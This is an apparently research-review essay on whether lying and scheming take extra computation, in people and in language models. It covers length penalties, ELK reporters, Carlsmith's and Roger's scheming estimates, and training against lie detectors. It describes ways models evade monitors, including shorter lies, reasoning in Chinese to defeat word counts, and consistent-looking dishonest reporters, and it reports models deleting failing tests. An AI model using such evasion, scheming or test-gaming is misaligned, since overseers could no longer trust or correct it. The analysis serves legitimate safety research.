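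Mazzuca and colleagues conclude that training in one kind of inhibition transferred to lying, but the comparison groups make this doubtful. The gap also fell by 67 ms in students who pressed the key on the same side as the square, by 139 ms in students who responded to its colour, and by 121 ms in students who waited five minutes. None of these falls was significant on its own, but with 16 people per group, the trained group's fall of 192 ms is hard to tell apart from one of 139 ms. The claim also depends on the choice of statistical model. The researchers found a significant interaction between training and the change in the gap in a simpler model but not in a fuller one. They preferred the simpler model because it fit the data about as well with fewer parameters.

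Even if the effect is real, it may have little to do with deceit, because a "lie" in this task was just the opposite of the correct answer, and the students had spent their training giving opposite answers. Hu and colleagues and Van Bockstaele and colleagues guarded against this by adding items that everyone had to answer at face value, so participants could not complete the task just by swapping the two keys.

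In the largest recent study, *Inhibition and cognitive workload during deception about planned behavior* (Scheuble-Cabrera, Voltz and Beauducel, 2026), 114 people lied and told the truth about their own plans, such as getting married or learning an instrument, and then repeated the task. The extra time they took to lie fell from 317 to 238 ms. Brain responses that the researchers associate with conflict and mental workload still differed between lies and truths by about as much as before, and the researchers conclude that lying about one's plans does not get easier with practice. That conclusion seems too strong given the drop in response times, although participants practised lies and truths equally and told each lie only four times.

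The result also shows why a shrinking gap need not ruin a detector. People became more alike as well as faster, so the gap became slightly more reliable even as it shrank. By a rough calculation from the reported statistics, the average gap was 0.94 times its standard deviation across people in the first round and 1.16 times in the second. This ratio differs from the d' defined earlier, which uses the spread of individual answers, but the same arithmetic applies.

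Scheuble-Cabrera and colleagues also measured Machiavellianism, a tendency towards manipulation that goes with more frequent lying in everyday life. People who scored high did not have smaller gaps between lying and telling the truth, as they should have if frequent lying made every lie easier, though few participants had extreme scores. *Psychopathic Traits and Their Relationship with the Cognitive Costs and Compulsive Nature of Lying in Offenders* similarly reports that criminal offenders were substantially slower when they lied and made nearly twice as many errors. The study had no comparison group of non-offenders, so it can't show that offenders found lying as hard as other people do, but they still found it harder than telling the truth, whatever experience they had.

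These studies suggest that practice more reliably reduces the effort of telling the specific lies practiced than the effort of lying in general. This is probably because people can recall a false answer they have given many times, but when they face a question they haven't prepared for, they have to think of the truth and then replace it. This is why interviewers ask liars unexpected questions. The laboratory evidence is limited because all of these tasks had two possible answers, so the liar never had to invent anything. Rehearsal could save far more work on an elaborate story than on a yes or a no, but the story could also contain more details that nobody thought to rehearse.

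Six or forty-five repetitions is very little practice by the standards of machine learning. We can infer little from it about the effect of thousands of repetitions, or about a liar who had rehearsed answers to nearly every question an examiner might think of. Experiments on models trained to lie can test these cases more directly.

### Liars who come to believe the lie

Practice may eventually change what the liar believes. Psychology in Action's *Lying Can Reconstruct Memory* describes how telling a lie can create a false memory, especially when the lie mixes true elements with false ones. For example, an offender might build an alibi from a real evening on another date and later have trouble keeping the two evenings apart.

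Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, argue that people evolved to deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. Someone who believes a falsehood won't show the signs of lying that a knowing liar may give off. They argue that self-deception also removes the mental load of deceiving and can reduce the punishment if the truth comes out. To explain how one person can be both deceiver and deceived, they propose that some mental contents are separate from others. For example, a person might consciously believe something false while unconsciously remembering the truth.

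If this is right, self-deception is a more serious problem for cost-based detection than rehearsal is. While a rehearsed liar can still be caught by a question they did not prepare for, someone who believes the story can answer such a question with no more effort than any other honest but mistaken witness.

Jian, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Self-Deception Reduces Cognitive Load*, tried to measure how much self-deception reduces cognitive load. They gave students two general-knowledge tests. One group could see the answers during the first test and then had to predict their scores on a second test without answers. They predicted much higher scores than a control group that had never seen any answers, which the researchers took as a sign that they had deceived themselves about how much they knew. The deception group also saw the answers, but afterwards marked their own second test and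 reported the score, knowing that nobody would check.

Everyone then rated how demanding the task had been, from 0 to 100. The average was 62.0 in the deception group, 33.8 in the self-deception group and 28.6 in the control group. Self-deception therefore appeared only slightly more demanding than honesty and about half as demanding as deception.

The experiment can't support that conclusion, because the groups did different things. Marking a test and reporting the result is extra work even for someone who does it honestly, and the article gives no evidence that the students in the deception group inflated their scores. The ratings are also people's impressions of their effort, not a cost signal such as response time. Finally, the reported averages and standard deviations imply an F value of around 105 for the difference between the groups, but the article gives 11.29.

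A second experiment is more relevant to whether self-deceivers still know the truth. Students learned 60 words and were told they would later have to conceal half of them, either from a teacher or from another student. They then saw the first character of each word and wrote down whatever came to mind. Those who expected to deceive a teacher produced fewer of the words they were supposed to conceal, 5.4 on average against 7.4. Their recall recovered once the researchers called off the deception. Jian and colleagues interpret this as a temporary loss of memory that serves self-deception, which people use more when they face someone of higher status.

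Yet students who deliberately tried to remember the words showed no such loss. They could still retrieve the truth, though it came to mind less readily, which falls short of believing a falsehood. This is closer to the possibility raised at the start, that a liar must have the true belief but need not call it to mind.

### Objections to the evolutionary argument

The theory that self-deception evolved to hide the effort of lying assumes that conscious liars run a serious risk of exposure. But Hu and colleagues point out that people are generally poor at spotting lies from behaviour. If listeners rarely notice the effort behind a lie, self-deception has little to hide and would have brought little evolutionary advantage. Defenders can reply that our ancestors lied to people who knew them well and could check their stories, and that strangers in a laboratory are a poor substitute for such listeners.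 But checking a story is different from noticing the speaker's effort, and it would catch a sincere falsehood as easily as a lie.

Practice also makes lying easier, with fewer drawbacks than self-deception. Hu's participants removed most of the delay in a single session and still knew who they were. A self-deceiver gives up accurate beliefs, which are useful for much more than lying. Von Hippel and Trivers acknowledge that self-deception has drawbacks, and their proposal that the truth survives unconsciously would reduce them. But the mind would then have to keep the truth out of awareness during the lie and retrieve it when needed, and it is unclear why this should take no effort.

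Another objection is that much of what looks like self-deception may be ordinary error. The students who predicted high scores after seeing the answers might have misjudged how much the answers had helped. Jian and colleagues found that students who had to memorize twelve different digits overestimated their scores by more than students with an easier memory task, and they took this to mean that mental load encourages self-deception. But distracted people may just be worse judges of their own ability. To show self-deception, an experiment needs evidence that the person still knows the truth at some level, not just a prediction that was too high.

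### Whether a self-deceiver is lying

Someone who has completely forgotten the truth and believes a false claim is mistaken, not lying, even if the belief began as a lie. A lie detector is therefore correct not to flag them. The listener is still misled, and no lie detector can help, whether it measures response times, brain activity or a model's internal activations. These methods all depend on a conflict between what the speaker says and believes, and here there isn't one. The only remedy is to check the claim against other evidence.

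Von Hippel and Trivers describe a harder case, a divided mind in which the truth is still stored but the speaker does not consult it. Whether this counts as lying depends on whether the stored truth or the stated falsehood is the speaker's belief. The procedure that Ren and colleagues use for language models suggests a practical way to settle this by asking again when the speaker has nothing to gain from the falsehood. If the speaker then gives the true answer, they had it all along, and the earlier statement can count as a lie. By that standard, the students who were preparing to deceive a teacher still held the truth.

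A cost-based detector would probably miss a lie told by a speaker to whom the truth never comes to mind, because the speaker has nothing to suppress. If the speaker were a model, an activation-based detector might still pick up the stored truth, but these experiments on people are not evidence that it would.

Deceivers can gain only so much by believing their own lies, because anyone who lies as part of a plan needs to know the truth to carry out the plan. An embezzler who sincerely believed that the books balanced could pass a lie detector test, but would not know which ledger to hide from the auditor.

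## Penalizing computation to favour honesty

If lying takes more computation than telling the truth, developers could penalize computation during training so that a model scores better by being honest. Researchers call a preference for fast models a speed prior. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, a forum post, presents it as a possible defence against deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only because this serves other goals. The proposal is attractive partly because nobody has to label which answers are lies. But the penalty also rewards a model for finding lies that take less computation, which are the ones a detector that looks for extra computation is most likely to miss.

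### When the penalty favours lying

Under this proposal, training maximizes

reward − λ × cost

where the cost could be the number of reasoning tokens, and λ (lambda) is the price of each token in points of reward. Suppose a truthful answer takes 100 tokens and a lie takes 200, which is about the ratio that Morales and colleagues measured in GPT-OSS. The lie earns one extra point because it pleases the grader, and λ is 0.02.

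| | Reward | Tokens | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful answer | 0 | 100 | −2.0 |
| Long lie | 1 | 200 | −3.0 |
| Short lie | 1 | 120 | −1.4 |

The 200-token lie earns one point more than the truth but costs two points more, so training favours honesty. If the model can tell the same lie in 120 tokens, the extra cost is only 0.4 points, and training favours lying. In general, lying pays whenever

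cost gap < gain from lying / λ

With these numbers, the model earns more reward by lying whenever the lie takes up to 50 more tokens than the truth. The penalty favours honesty only while the model can't find such a lie.

Lies that still bring more reward than honesty despite the penalty are also harder to detect. Suppose token counts are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 50, and overseers set the detector's threshold so that it wrongly flags 5 per cent of truthful answers. The detector would catch about 64 per cent of lies that average 200 tokens, but only 11 per cent of those that average 120.

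Developers could respond by raising λ. Above 0.05, the penalty for even the 120-token lie exceeds the reward it gains. But the penalty applies equally to honest work. At a λ of 0.05, 20 tokens cancel out one point of reward, so a model that earns one point for a correct solution would do better to guess than to spend 21 extra tokens finding it. Hard mathematics problems can take thousands of tokens. *Distillation of How Likely is Deceptive Alignment* summarizes a similar objection from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who accepts that deceptive models use more computation than honest ones but doubts that developers could penalize computation enough without making their models uncompetitive.

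The timing of the penalty may matter too. If λ starts at 0.005, the 200-token lie still earns more reward than honesty, so the model keeps lying while training pushes it towards shorter lies. By the time developers raise λ to 0.02, the model may already have learned the 120-token version. A strong penalty from the start could eliminate the lie before the model learned to shorten it. A company that first adds a mild penalty to save money, and only later raises it to deter deception, would risk training the model to lie more briefly first.

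### The length penalties that developers already use

Developers do penalize long reasoning, and models turn out to need much less of it than they use. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, gave wrong answers a reward of zero and correct answers

1 − α × S

where S is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the answer's length, compared with other correct answers to the same question, and α sets the strength of the penalty. After only 100 steps of training, a model with 7 billion parameters used about 50 per cent fewer tokens on simple mathematics problems, 30 per cent fewer on harder ones and 16 per cent fewer on competition problems, with little change in accuracy. Researchers at NVIDIA went further in *DLER* (2025). They cut answers off at a length limit during training and reduced output by more than 70 per cent, while exceeding the accuracy of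 earlier methods.

Neither experiment measured lying, but the formula suggests this kind of penalty could do little against it. Arora and Zanette keep α below 1 so that a long correct answer always scores higher than a short wrong one. If the grader mistakes a lie for the correct answer and rejects the truth, the lie will score higher however long each answer is. The penalty can favour honesty only when the grader would otherwise score the truth and the lie equally.

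Other length penalties would affect lies differently. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, compared three of them on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning text.) One method, ThinkPrune, cuts answers off at a fixed limit and doesn't penalize length below it. If the limit were 1,000 tokens, neither the 200-token lie nor the 100-token truth would be penalized. The method would then give the model no incentive to be honest, though the difference in length might remain for a detector to measure.

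The L1 method gives the model a target length and penalizes any departure from it:

reward = correctness − α × |target − length|

Suppose the target is 150 tokens. The truth is 50 tokens too short and the lie is 50 too long, so both receive the same penalty. A model that learned to hit the target exactly would use 150 tokens either way. Its token count would then no longer help a detector.

The third method is closest to the original proposal, because it rewards an answer for being shorter than the model's other answers to the same question. A truthful answer would then be compared directly with longer lies. But answers graded wrong earn no bonus for being short, so this method also fails when the grader marks the lie correct and the truth wrong.

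Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained the models on competition mathematics and then tested them on other tasks. The models with shortened reasoning were no more likely than the originals to change their advice to suit the user's views. This is mild reassurance that shorter reasoning doesn't make models less honest, but it doesn't suggest that it makes them more honest.

The tightest length target did make one kind of outside influence harder to spot. In a medical test, the researchers added a sentence to each question that presented a wrong option as the popular choice. When one Qwen model followed the hint, a second model judged from its reasoning whether the hint had played a part. The second model found no influence from the hint in 6 per cent of these cases before training and 40 per cent after. This result concerns the content of the reasoning and does not bear directly on token counts,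 but it suggests that a length penalty could also hurt overseers who read the reasoning.

A model may also lower its measured computation without doing less work. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite an experiment by MacDermott and colleagues (2025) in which training penalized models for the number of words they used, and the models learned to exploit this by reasoning in Chinese. Presumably the counter relied on the spaces between words, which written Chinese does not use. If models evade a penalty this way, it does not favour honesty, and the word count is no longer a usable measure of computation.

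Even a penalty that does reduce reasoning could make a model less honest. The proposal assumes that lying takes more reasoning than telling the truth, but Yuan and colleagues found that models were more likely to choose honesty after they had reasoned. If a model gives the dishonest answer by default and needs to reason to reach the honest one, the penalty favours deception. Yuan and colleagues contrast their finding with studies of people, who tend to become less honest when they have time to deliberate.

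Their other measurements are more favourable to a penalty. In cases where reasoning had changed the model's answer, they asked for that answer after each sentence of reasoning. Models that finished with an honest answer settled on it earlier than models that finished by recommending deception. A moderate penalty might therefore leave enough reasoning for the model to reach the honest answer, while a severe one would not.

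### Reporting what the model knows

Penalizing computation makes sense only if dishonesty takes more computation than honesty. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examined this assumption in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions. If someone is going to tamper with the camera, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering to forecast the picture. A second part, the reporter, answers questions about what is really happening, such as whether the diamond is still there.

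Developers can train the reporter only on cases that people understand well enough to label correctly. Two very different reporters would give perfect answers to all of them:

- The direct translator finds what the predictor knows about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as its answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator differ only when the tampering is too clever for people to notice. If the diamond is gone but still appears on camera, the direct translator outputs "gone" and the human simulator outputs "safe". Nothing in the training data favours one over the other.

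Christiano and colleagues therefore considered adding a penalty for computation time. Training would minimize

error + λ × time the reporter takes to answer

Since neither reporter makes errors in training, training favours the faster one, even if λ is tiny. This case is more favourable to honesty than the earlier example, where lying earned an extra point. But the penalty applies to computation inside the network, so applying the analysis to reasoning tokens assumes that their number rises and falls with that computation.

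At first sight, the direct translator should be faster than the human simulator because it can look up the answer to a question. The human simulator has to work out what a person would conclude about the whole scene, even to answer one question.

But looking up the answer may also take a lot of computation. A very capable predictor might represent the vault in trillions of small pieces, and the direct translator would have to combine many of them to answer a question about a diamond. Suppose that simulating a person always takes a million steps, and that translation takes one step for every thousand variables in the predictor. Translation is then faster for predictors with fewer than a billion variables. With ten trillion variables, translation takes ten billion steps, so the penalty favours the human simulator.

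The direct translator might still need less computation than the human simulator, because it can reuse the predictor's work. Inferring what lies behind a video can be extremely hard, and a human simulator that does this as well as possible may need more and more time. The predictor has already done such inference to make its forecast, so the direct translator can start from the results. If this saves more work as the predictor grows, the direct translator could continue to need less computation at any size.

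In Christiano and colleagues' counterexample, the training questions don't require very hard inference, so the human simulator needs a roughly fixed amount of computation. It becomes the faster reporter once the predictor is large enough. Adding harder questions doesn't necessarily help, because the direct translator may be unable to answer them either. For example, no reporter could read an encrypted message without the key. Developers would need questions that are hard for the human simulator but easy for a reporter that reuses the predictor's work. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that such questions exist.

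They would also accept a partial success. Even if the fastest reporter were not always honest, it might use direct translation as one of its shortcuts. Developers could then try to extract its method for reading out what the predictor knows.

The counterexample doesn't show that a time penalty would fail on any actual model. Christiano and colleagues were looking for a method that works in the worst case, so a counterexample only had to be possible, however unlikely. Their report also notes that the predictor may already contain a good model of human behaviour, which the reporter could reuse. This may be a more serious problem for language models. They learn largely by predicting what people write, so looking up what a person would believe may take them as little computation as looking up the truth.

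A human simulator also never looks for the truth, so in the earlier breakdown of the cost gap, the computation spent on finding and suppressing it would be zero. Its only extra work would be modelling its audience, which a language model has had a lot of practice doing.

### Charging for late answers

Christiano and colleagues also considered counting the predictor's computation toward the reporter's penalty, so that the penalty is larger when the reporter uses results that the predictor computes late. This resembles a penalty on the depth signal described earlier, which measures how late in the network an answer settles.

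Suppose a robber steals the diamond behind a fake screen, which may later rip and reveal the theft. An honest reporter can answer once the predictor has computed that the robber takes the diamond. A human simulator has to wait until the predictor has also computed whether the screen will rip, because a person's belief depends on that. The computation penalty therefore favours the honest reporter, which can answer earlier.

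But what people will believe can also become clear before the truth does. For example, a robber might first make the camera permanently show a safe diamond, then steal the real one only if nobody can find out. Once the robber has tampered with the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the robber may or may not take it. A reporter that predicts what people will believe can answer "safe" immediately, while an honest reporter has to wait. The penalty then favours the misleading answer, and a detector that treats late answers as suspicious would flag the honest one.

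### Checking answers against one another

A human simulator considers each case separately, so overseers can also catch it by comparing its answers across cases. Suppose it reports tampering in one case where a person would notice it, but denies tampering in an almost identical case where a person would not. Each answer looks reasonable by itself, but together they suggest that the reporter is basing its answers on what people can see. Christiano and colleagues propose running the reporter on many inputs and penalizing patterns that a person would find implausible.

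In one example, an innocent-looking action, such as repeatedly reading one location in a computer's memory, helps to corrupt the camera. When this action occurs, the predictor assigns a 49 per cent chance to tampering and a 1 per cent chance to the vault stopping the robber, so the diamond should look safe about half the time. A person who doesn't understand the trick would expect it to look safe only 2 per cent of the time.

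When the diamond looks safe, the human simulator reasons like the person it simulates, to whom tampering and a successful defence seem equally likely explanations. Across all cases, it reports tampering 25 per cent of the time, a safe diamond 25 per cent of the time, and both together only 0.5 per cent of the time, whereas unrelated events with those frequencies would coincide about 6 per cent of the time. The direct translator reports tampering 49 per cent of the time, a safe diamond 1 per cent and both together 0.5 per cent, as one would expect if tampering and defence were unrelated. Penalizing the human simulator's odd negative correlation would therefore favour the direct translator, which is the honest reporter.

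To avoid this penalty, a dishonest reporter must make each answer consistent with those it would give in other cases, without knowing which cases the overseers will compare. The number of possible cases grows exponentially. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a result in complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. Someone checking a claim can verify much more by questioning two provers who can't communicate than by questioning one, because the two provers' answers must agree.

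Consistency checks and computation penalties support each other, because the checks increase the extra computation that a lie requires and the penalty lowers the model's reward for using it. In the earlier token example, a check that forced the model to spend 60 more tokens on its 120-token lie would make honesty the better-rewarded choice again at the original λ of 0.02. The wider gap in computation between lying and honesty would also help a detector, whereas raising λ encourages the model to close that gap.

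However, a reporter could learn to look consistent without being honest. Christiano and colleagues describe how it might start with the human simulator's answers, search for places where a person's mistakes would produce a suspicious correlation, and adjust the answers to cancel that correlation. To know which way to adjust them, it would have to know how the person is mistaken, which might seem to require running the enormous predictor many times.

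A reporter might be able to cheat using only a medium-sized model of the world, though. Suppose the human model has size N, the medium model 2N and the predictor a trillion times N. The medium model could catch many of the human's mistakes, and the reporter could use it thousands of times with far less computation than translating from the predictor would take. Christiano and colleagues call their general argument for this kind of cheating "very far from watertight", and think some consistency check might still give honesty a large advantage.

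The Alignment Research Center then offered prizes for better ideas, and its *ELK prize results* describes 197 proposals, which earned $274,000 in total. One family of proposals would reward reporters whose answers change with the predictor's internal state, because a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video looks the same. But a dishonest reporter could use that state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the video. If simulating a person is much faster than translating, this trick is also faster than translating.

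Another family of proposals would compress the predictor's state so that it could still be used to answer questions but no longer revealed what the camera shows. The Alignment Research Center judged that this makes a dishonest reporter's job harder, because the most obvious way to cheat requires going through every possible world. In some settings, a reporter can cheat with less computation, so these proposals don't guarantee honesty.

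### How much work scheming takes

A dishonest model may not need to lie during training. Carlsmith considers schemers, models that do well in training so that they can gain power later. A schemer can give the same answers as an honest model throughout training, so scoring the answers doesn't reveal it. But it has to think about things that an honest model can ignore. In the earlier formula, scheming earns no extra reward in training, so even a small penalty for the extra computation should count against it.

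Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of extra thinking. A schemer has to work out that doing well in training serves its goals, and it has to keep checking whether the time has come to act against its overseers. It may also try to undermine them in the meantime, for instance by hiding weaknesses in the code it writes. He expects the first to be fairly easy. Checking is harder when overseers set traps, and undermining them is harder still. He points out that a spy on the Manhattan Project could seem loyal just by doing the job, but would have found it much harder to sabotage the project without getting caught.

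To estimate how much computation scheming takes, he imagines a network with 1,000 layers that performs fewer than 10,000 sequential steps on each input. If the model spends at least ten of those steps deciding to do well in training before it starts its actual task, scheming uses about 0.1 per cent of the available computation.

Carlsmith compares this with a possible advantage of scheming. Many different goals could lead a model to scheme, including very simple ones, and training may favour simple models. He estimates that a simpler goal would free at most a millionth of the model's parameters. The extra computation for scheming is a thousand times larger as a share of the model's total computation, so he thinks that speed probably counts against schemers more than simplicity counts in their favour. This assumes that a given percentage of computation matters about as much in training as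 the same percentage of parameters, and nobody knows whether it does.

Carlsmith calls the calculation "very initial and hazy". The ten steps are an assumption. A model might do the extra thinking in parallel with its task, which would cause less delay, or remember its conclusion instead of working it out each time. He adds that effects this small could easily be "in the noise" compared with factors such as how much room developers give a model to reason or when they stop training it.

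The estimate also fits current reasoning models poorly, because it describes a single pass through the network. If the same network wrote 1,000 reasoning tokens, it would go through its layers 1,000 times and perform about ten million steps in sequence. Ten steps spent on scheming would then be 0.0001 per cent of the total. If the model wrote out its scheming in 20 of those tokens, scheming would take up 2 per cent of the computation. The speed argument's strength therefore depends heavily on whether scheming has to appear in the reasoning text or can happen within a single pass.

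### Whether training would notice

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, doubts that the extra computation required for scheming matters for reasoning models. In *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, Roger argues that their training leaves room for more unnecessary reasoning than scheming would need. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, could reason at length, and a few wasted sentences would hardly have affected its score.

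Arora and Zanette's formula shows roughly how large the penalty for scheming would be. Suppose scheming adds ten tokens to each answer, correct answers to a question vary in length with a standard deviation of 1,000 tokens, and α is 0.2. For an answer of average length, the ten tokens lower the reward by about 0.0005, from roughly 0.9. Training can pick up a difference this small if it is consistent across enough answers, but other influences on the model could easily outweigh it.

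Roger proposes an experiment to test the claim. Researchers would start with a model that writes a short scheming passage at the beginning of its reasoning, then train it about as much as DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, with a mild penalty on length. Roger forecasts a 75 per cent chance that the scheming would survive. The forecast covers only a mild penalty.

Besides slack, Roger cites the training method's poor exploration. Training by reward compares only answers that the model produces. If every answer begins with the same scheming passage, there is no answer without it to compare, so a penalty can't favour leaving the passage out, even if the model would score just as well without it.

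The experiments on shorter reasoning provide some evidence against the forecast. Arora and Zanette removed half of a model's tokens on easy problems in 100 steps, and *DLER* removed more than 70 per cent, so training can remove unneeded reasoning quickly when developers prioritize it. A short scheming passage that doesn't raise the score seems easy to remove in the same way. But most unneeded reasoning, such as repeated checks of a finished calculation, probably appears in only some answers, so training can favour the answers without it. A passage that opens every answer might survive much longer because there are no answers without it to favour.

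Training without a length penalty can even make the problem worse. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) studied models with a slight tendency to behave differently when unmonitored. After training that had no length penalty and never rewarded scheming, the models reasoned much more about oversight.

Roger rejects the speed argument but still lowers the estimated chance of scheming in the first AIs able to speed up alignment research tenfold, from about 25 to about 15 per cent. One reason is that the same weights produce a model's quick answers and its long reasoning, and a quick answer leaves little computation for plotting. If a model behaves well when it answers quickly, Roger expects some of that character to carry over when it has time to think. Developers might encourage honesty by training good behaviour into quick answers, without penalizing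 long reasoning.

Roger is also optimistic because reasoning models had shown no signs of scheming in ordinary training. After one commenter objected that an OpenAI model had reasoned at great length about how to get reward, Roger narrowed this claim to environments that don't push models towards such behaviour. The dispute matters for how likely schemers are to arise, but not for whether a mild length penalty would remove them.

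If Roger is right about slack, scheming could still require extra computation after training, but the difference might be too small for overseers to use. Ten extra tokens against a standard deviation of 1,000 give a d' of 0.01, which is useless for judging a single answer. To detect the difference in averages, overseers would need roughly 80,000 answers with the scheming passage and as many without it, and they would already have to know which were which.

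## Training with a lie detector in the loop

A penalty on reasoning length applies to honest and dishonest answers alike. With a lie detector, developers can instead lower the reward for just the lies it flags, but the model may then learn to tell lies the detector misses rather than learn to be honest. Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave tested which of these happens in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. Their detector used the model's activations, so their results don't automatically apply to cost signals.

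### How the detector affects the labels

Cundy and Gleave used several language models to write about 65,000 examples, each with background information, a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive answer. In one example, a faulty filter has led an app to recommend unsuitable content to children. The company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive answer is that nothing has. An answer counts as deceptive only if it contradicts the background information.

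The protocol works as follows.

1. The researchers set aside 5 per cent of the examples and use them to train a detector, a simple classifier that reads the activations in the model's middle layer at the end of an answer.
2. They run the detector on the answers in the remaining examples.
3. An expensive labeller, who recognizes lies, reviews every answer that the detector flags. A cheap labeller, who prefers the lies, judges the rest.
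4. A lie that the detector misses earns 2 points, a truthful answer earns 1, and a lie that it catches earns −1. A truthful answer still earns 1 if the detector flags it, because the expensive labeller sees that it is true.
5. The points determine which answer in each pair the labellers are likely to prefer, and the model trains on these preferences.

No people took part in the labelling. Cundy and Gleave simulated both labellers with a standard formula, in which L is the number of points for the lie and T the number for the truth:

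probability of preferring the lie = e^L / (e^L + e^T)

A missed lie therefore beats the truth 73 per cent of the time, and a caught lie does so 12 per cent of the time. Cundy and Gleave give the second figure as 5 per cent, but the formula yields 12. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) also give 12 per cent in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, which applies the same protocol to models of up to 405 billion parameters.

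### When lying pays

Suppose the detector catches a fraction t of lies, whatever the model does. The average lie then earns

2 × (1 − t) − 1 × t = 2 − 3t

A truthful response scores 1 point, so it scores higher on average than a lie once the detector's true positive rate, t, exceeds one third. All the detectors in the main experiments exceeded this threshold, catching at least half of the lies in the dataset. At a true positive rate of 57 per cent, a lie scores an average of 0.29 points.

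But the catch rate is an average, and some kinds of lie may be caught less often. If the model finds a kind that the detector catches only 10 per cent of the time, those lies earn 1.7 points each, and training favours them over the truth. The value of t that matters is therefore the catch rate for the lies the model ends up telling, which may be far below the rate developers measured beforehand. Whether the model finds such lies depends on how much it explores, meaning how many different answers it tries during training.

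Random checks don't have this weakness, because no kind of lie is better than another at escaping them. They can also be enough to make honesty pay. Cundy and Gleave consider a detector with a true positive rate of 80 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent. Training it and reviewing the answers it flags would take 54,600 expensive labels for 120,000 answers. If the expensive labeller checked that many answers at random instead, 45.5 per cent of lies would be caught and the average lie would earn 0.64 points, still less than the truth. (The paper gives −0.29, but its own formula yields 0.64.)

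Random checking works here only because half of the answers in the dataset are lies, so the detector flags many answers and the labelling budget is large. If one answer in a hundred were a lie, the same detector would flag about 1.8 per cent of answers, and checking that share at random would leave the average lie worth 1.95 points. When lies are rare, developers need the detector to find them and have to accept the risk of evasion.

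### What the models learned

Cundy and Gleave mainly trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using two methods that differ in how much the model explores. In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the model writes eight answers to each question, and a reward model trained to predict the labellers' preferences scores them. If one of the eight is a kind of lie that the detector tends to miss, the model can be rewarded for it immediately. DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) is off-policy, meaning the model learns from answers it did not write during training, in this case only the pairs already in the dataset.

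The table shows three of the trained models, each tested on 100 questions.

| Method | True positive rate of the detector | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Across the experiments, GRPO produced models that deceived more than 85 per cent of the time when the true positive rate was too low. The paper's estimates of this threshold range from about 60 to 75 per cent, all far above one third, so exploration made a large difference. With DPO, deception stayed below 25 per cent at realistic true positive rates and rose gradually as the detector got worse. However, the original Llama model already deceived in 22 per cent of its answers, so the worst of these DPO results are no improvement.

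A high true positive rate lowers the average reward for lying and leaves the reward model few undetected lies to learn from. Among 60,000 lies, a detector with a rate of 95 per cent misses 3,000, while one with a rate of 57 per cent misses about 26,000. When Cundy and Gleave trained the reward model on each answer's exact points, and not just on which answer the labeller preferred, the turning point rose by about 15 percentage points. Some of the honesty therefore came from the reward model's failure to learn which lies escape detection, so developers with a better reward model would need a better detector.

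This can't be the whole explanation, though. When the true positive rate fell from 88 to 70 per cent, deception rose from about 25 to 90 per cent, but the share of missed lies that this reward model could recognize rose only from about 35 to 55 per cent.

KL regularization also kept models honest, because the reference model seldom lied. When the detector had a true positive rate of about 70 per cent and the KL penalty's weight, β, was below 0.05, around 90 per cent of GRPO answers were lies that it missed. Higher weights reduced deception towards zero. With a true positive rate of about 90 per cent, the weight mattered much less. Developers may not be able to rely on this protection, since Cundy and Gleave note that training for reasoning models uses increasingly low weights.

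### Updating the detector during training

Cundy and Gleave used the detector once, to label the data, and did not update it as the model changed. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested a more direct approach with probes, which are activation-based detectors. At each training step, the researchers adjusted the model's weights to lower the probe's score on the model's own answers, with a KL penalty to limit other changes.

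Researchers compared fixed and updated detectors in experiments on harmful requests. Models trained against a fixed detector soon stopped triggering it but kept complying with the requests. When the researchers updated the detector after every step, compliance fell substantially, although many of the new answers were evasive or garbled.

The results for honesty were better. The researchers trained a Qwen reasoning model against updated deception detectors. On 100 questions from the benchmark by Ren and colleagues, its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with the simplest detector and to 0.75 with the best one, and its answers remained coherent. A new detector trained on the finished model still had an AUC of at least 0.98, compared with 0.99 before training. The model therefore became more honest without becoming noticeably harder to monitor, at least on the kind of data used to train the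 detector.

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) report a similar success in reducing cheating on programming tasks, such as deleting a test that the code fails. When they trained with GRPO and a strong penalty from an activation-based detector, the share of passing solutions that involved cheating fell from 82–91 per cent to 1–5 per cent, and the detector remained accurate. They warn that a model may learn to evade a monitor that reads only visible text once training uses the monitor's score. Cheating differs from lying, and the prompts in this experiment explicitly allowed it, but the result shows that exploration doesn't always lead to evasion.

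### Why a cost signal may be easier to evade

No published experiment appears to have trained a model against a cost-based lie detector, and such tests are uncommon even for other kinds of lie detector. *Did you lie?* (2026) evaluated detectors on 31 models but did not train any model to evade them. Its discussion suggests that stronger claims about reliability may require such training.

The results for activation-based detectors probably make cost signals look more robust than they are. A model has thousands of activations, so when training changes the pattern that one detector uses, developers can often find another pattern that still separates lies from truths. A token count is a single number, so if lies and truthful answers take the same number of tokens, changing the threshold won't separate them.

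How a model can evade a detector also depends on which model the detector measures. Cundy and Gleave's detector read each answer through the activations of the original model, which stayed fixed, so the model in training had to write a different answer to evade it. A token count measures the model in training itself, which could evade detection by giving the same false answer after less reasoning.

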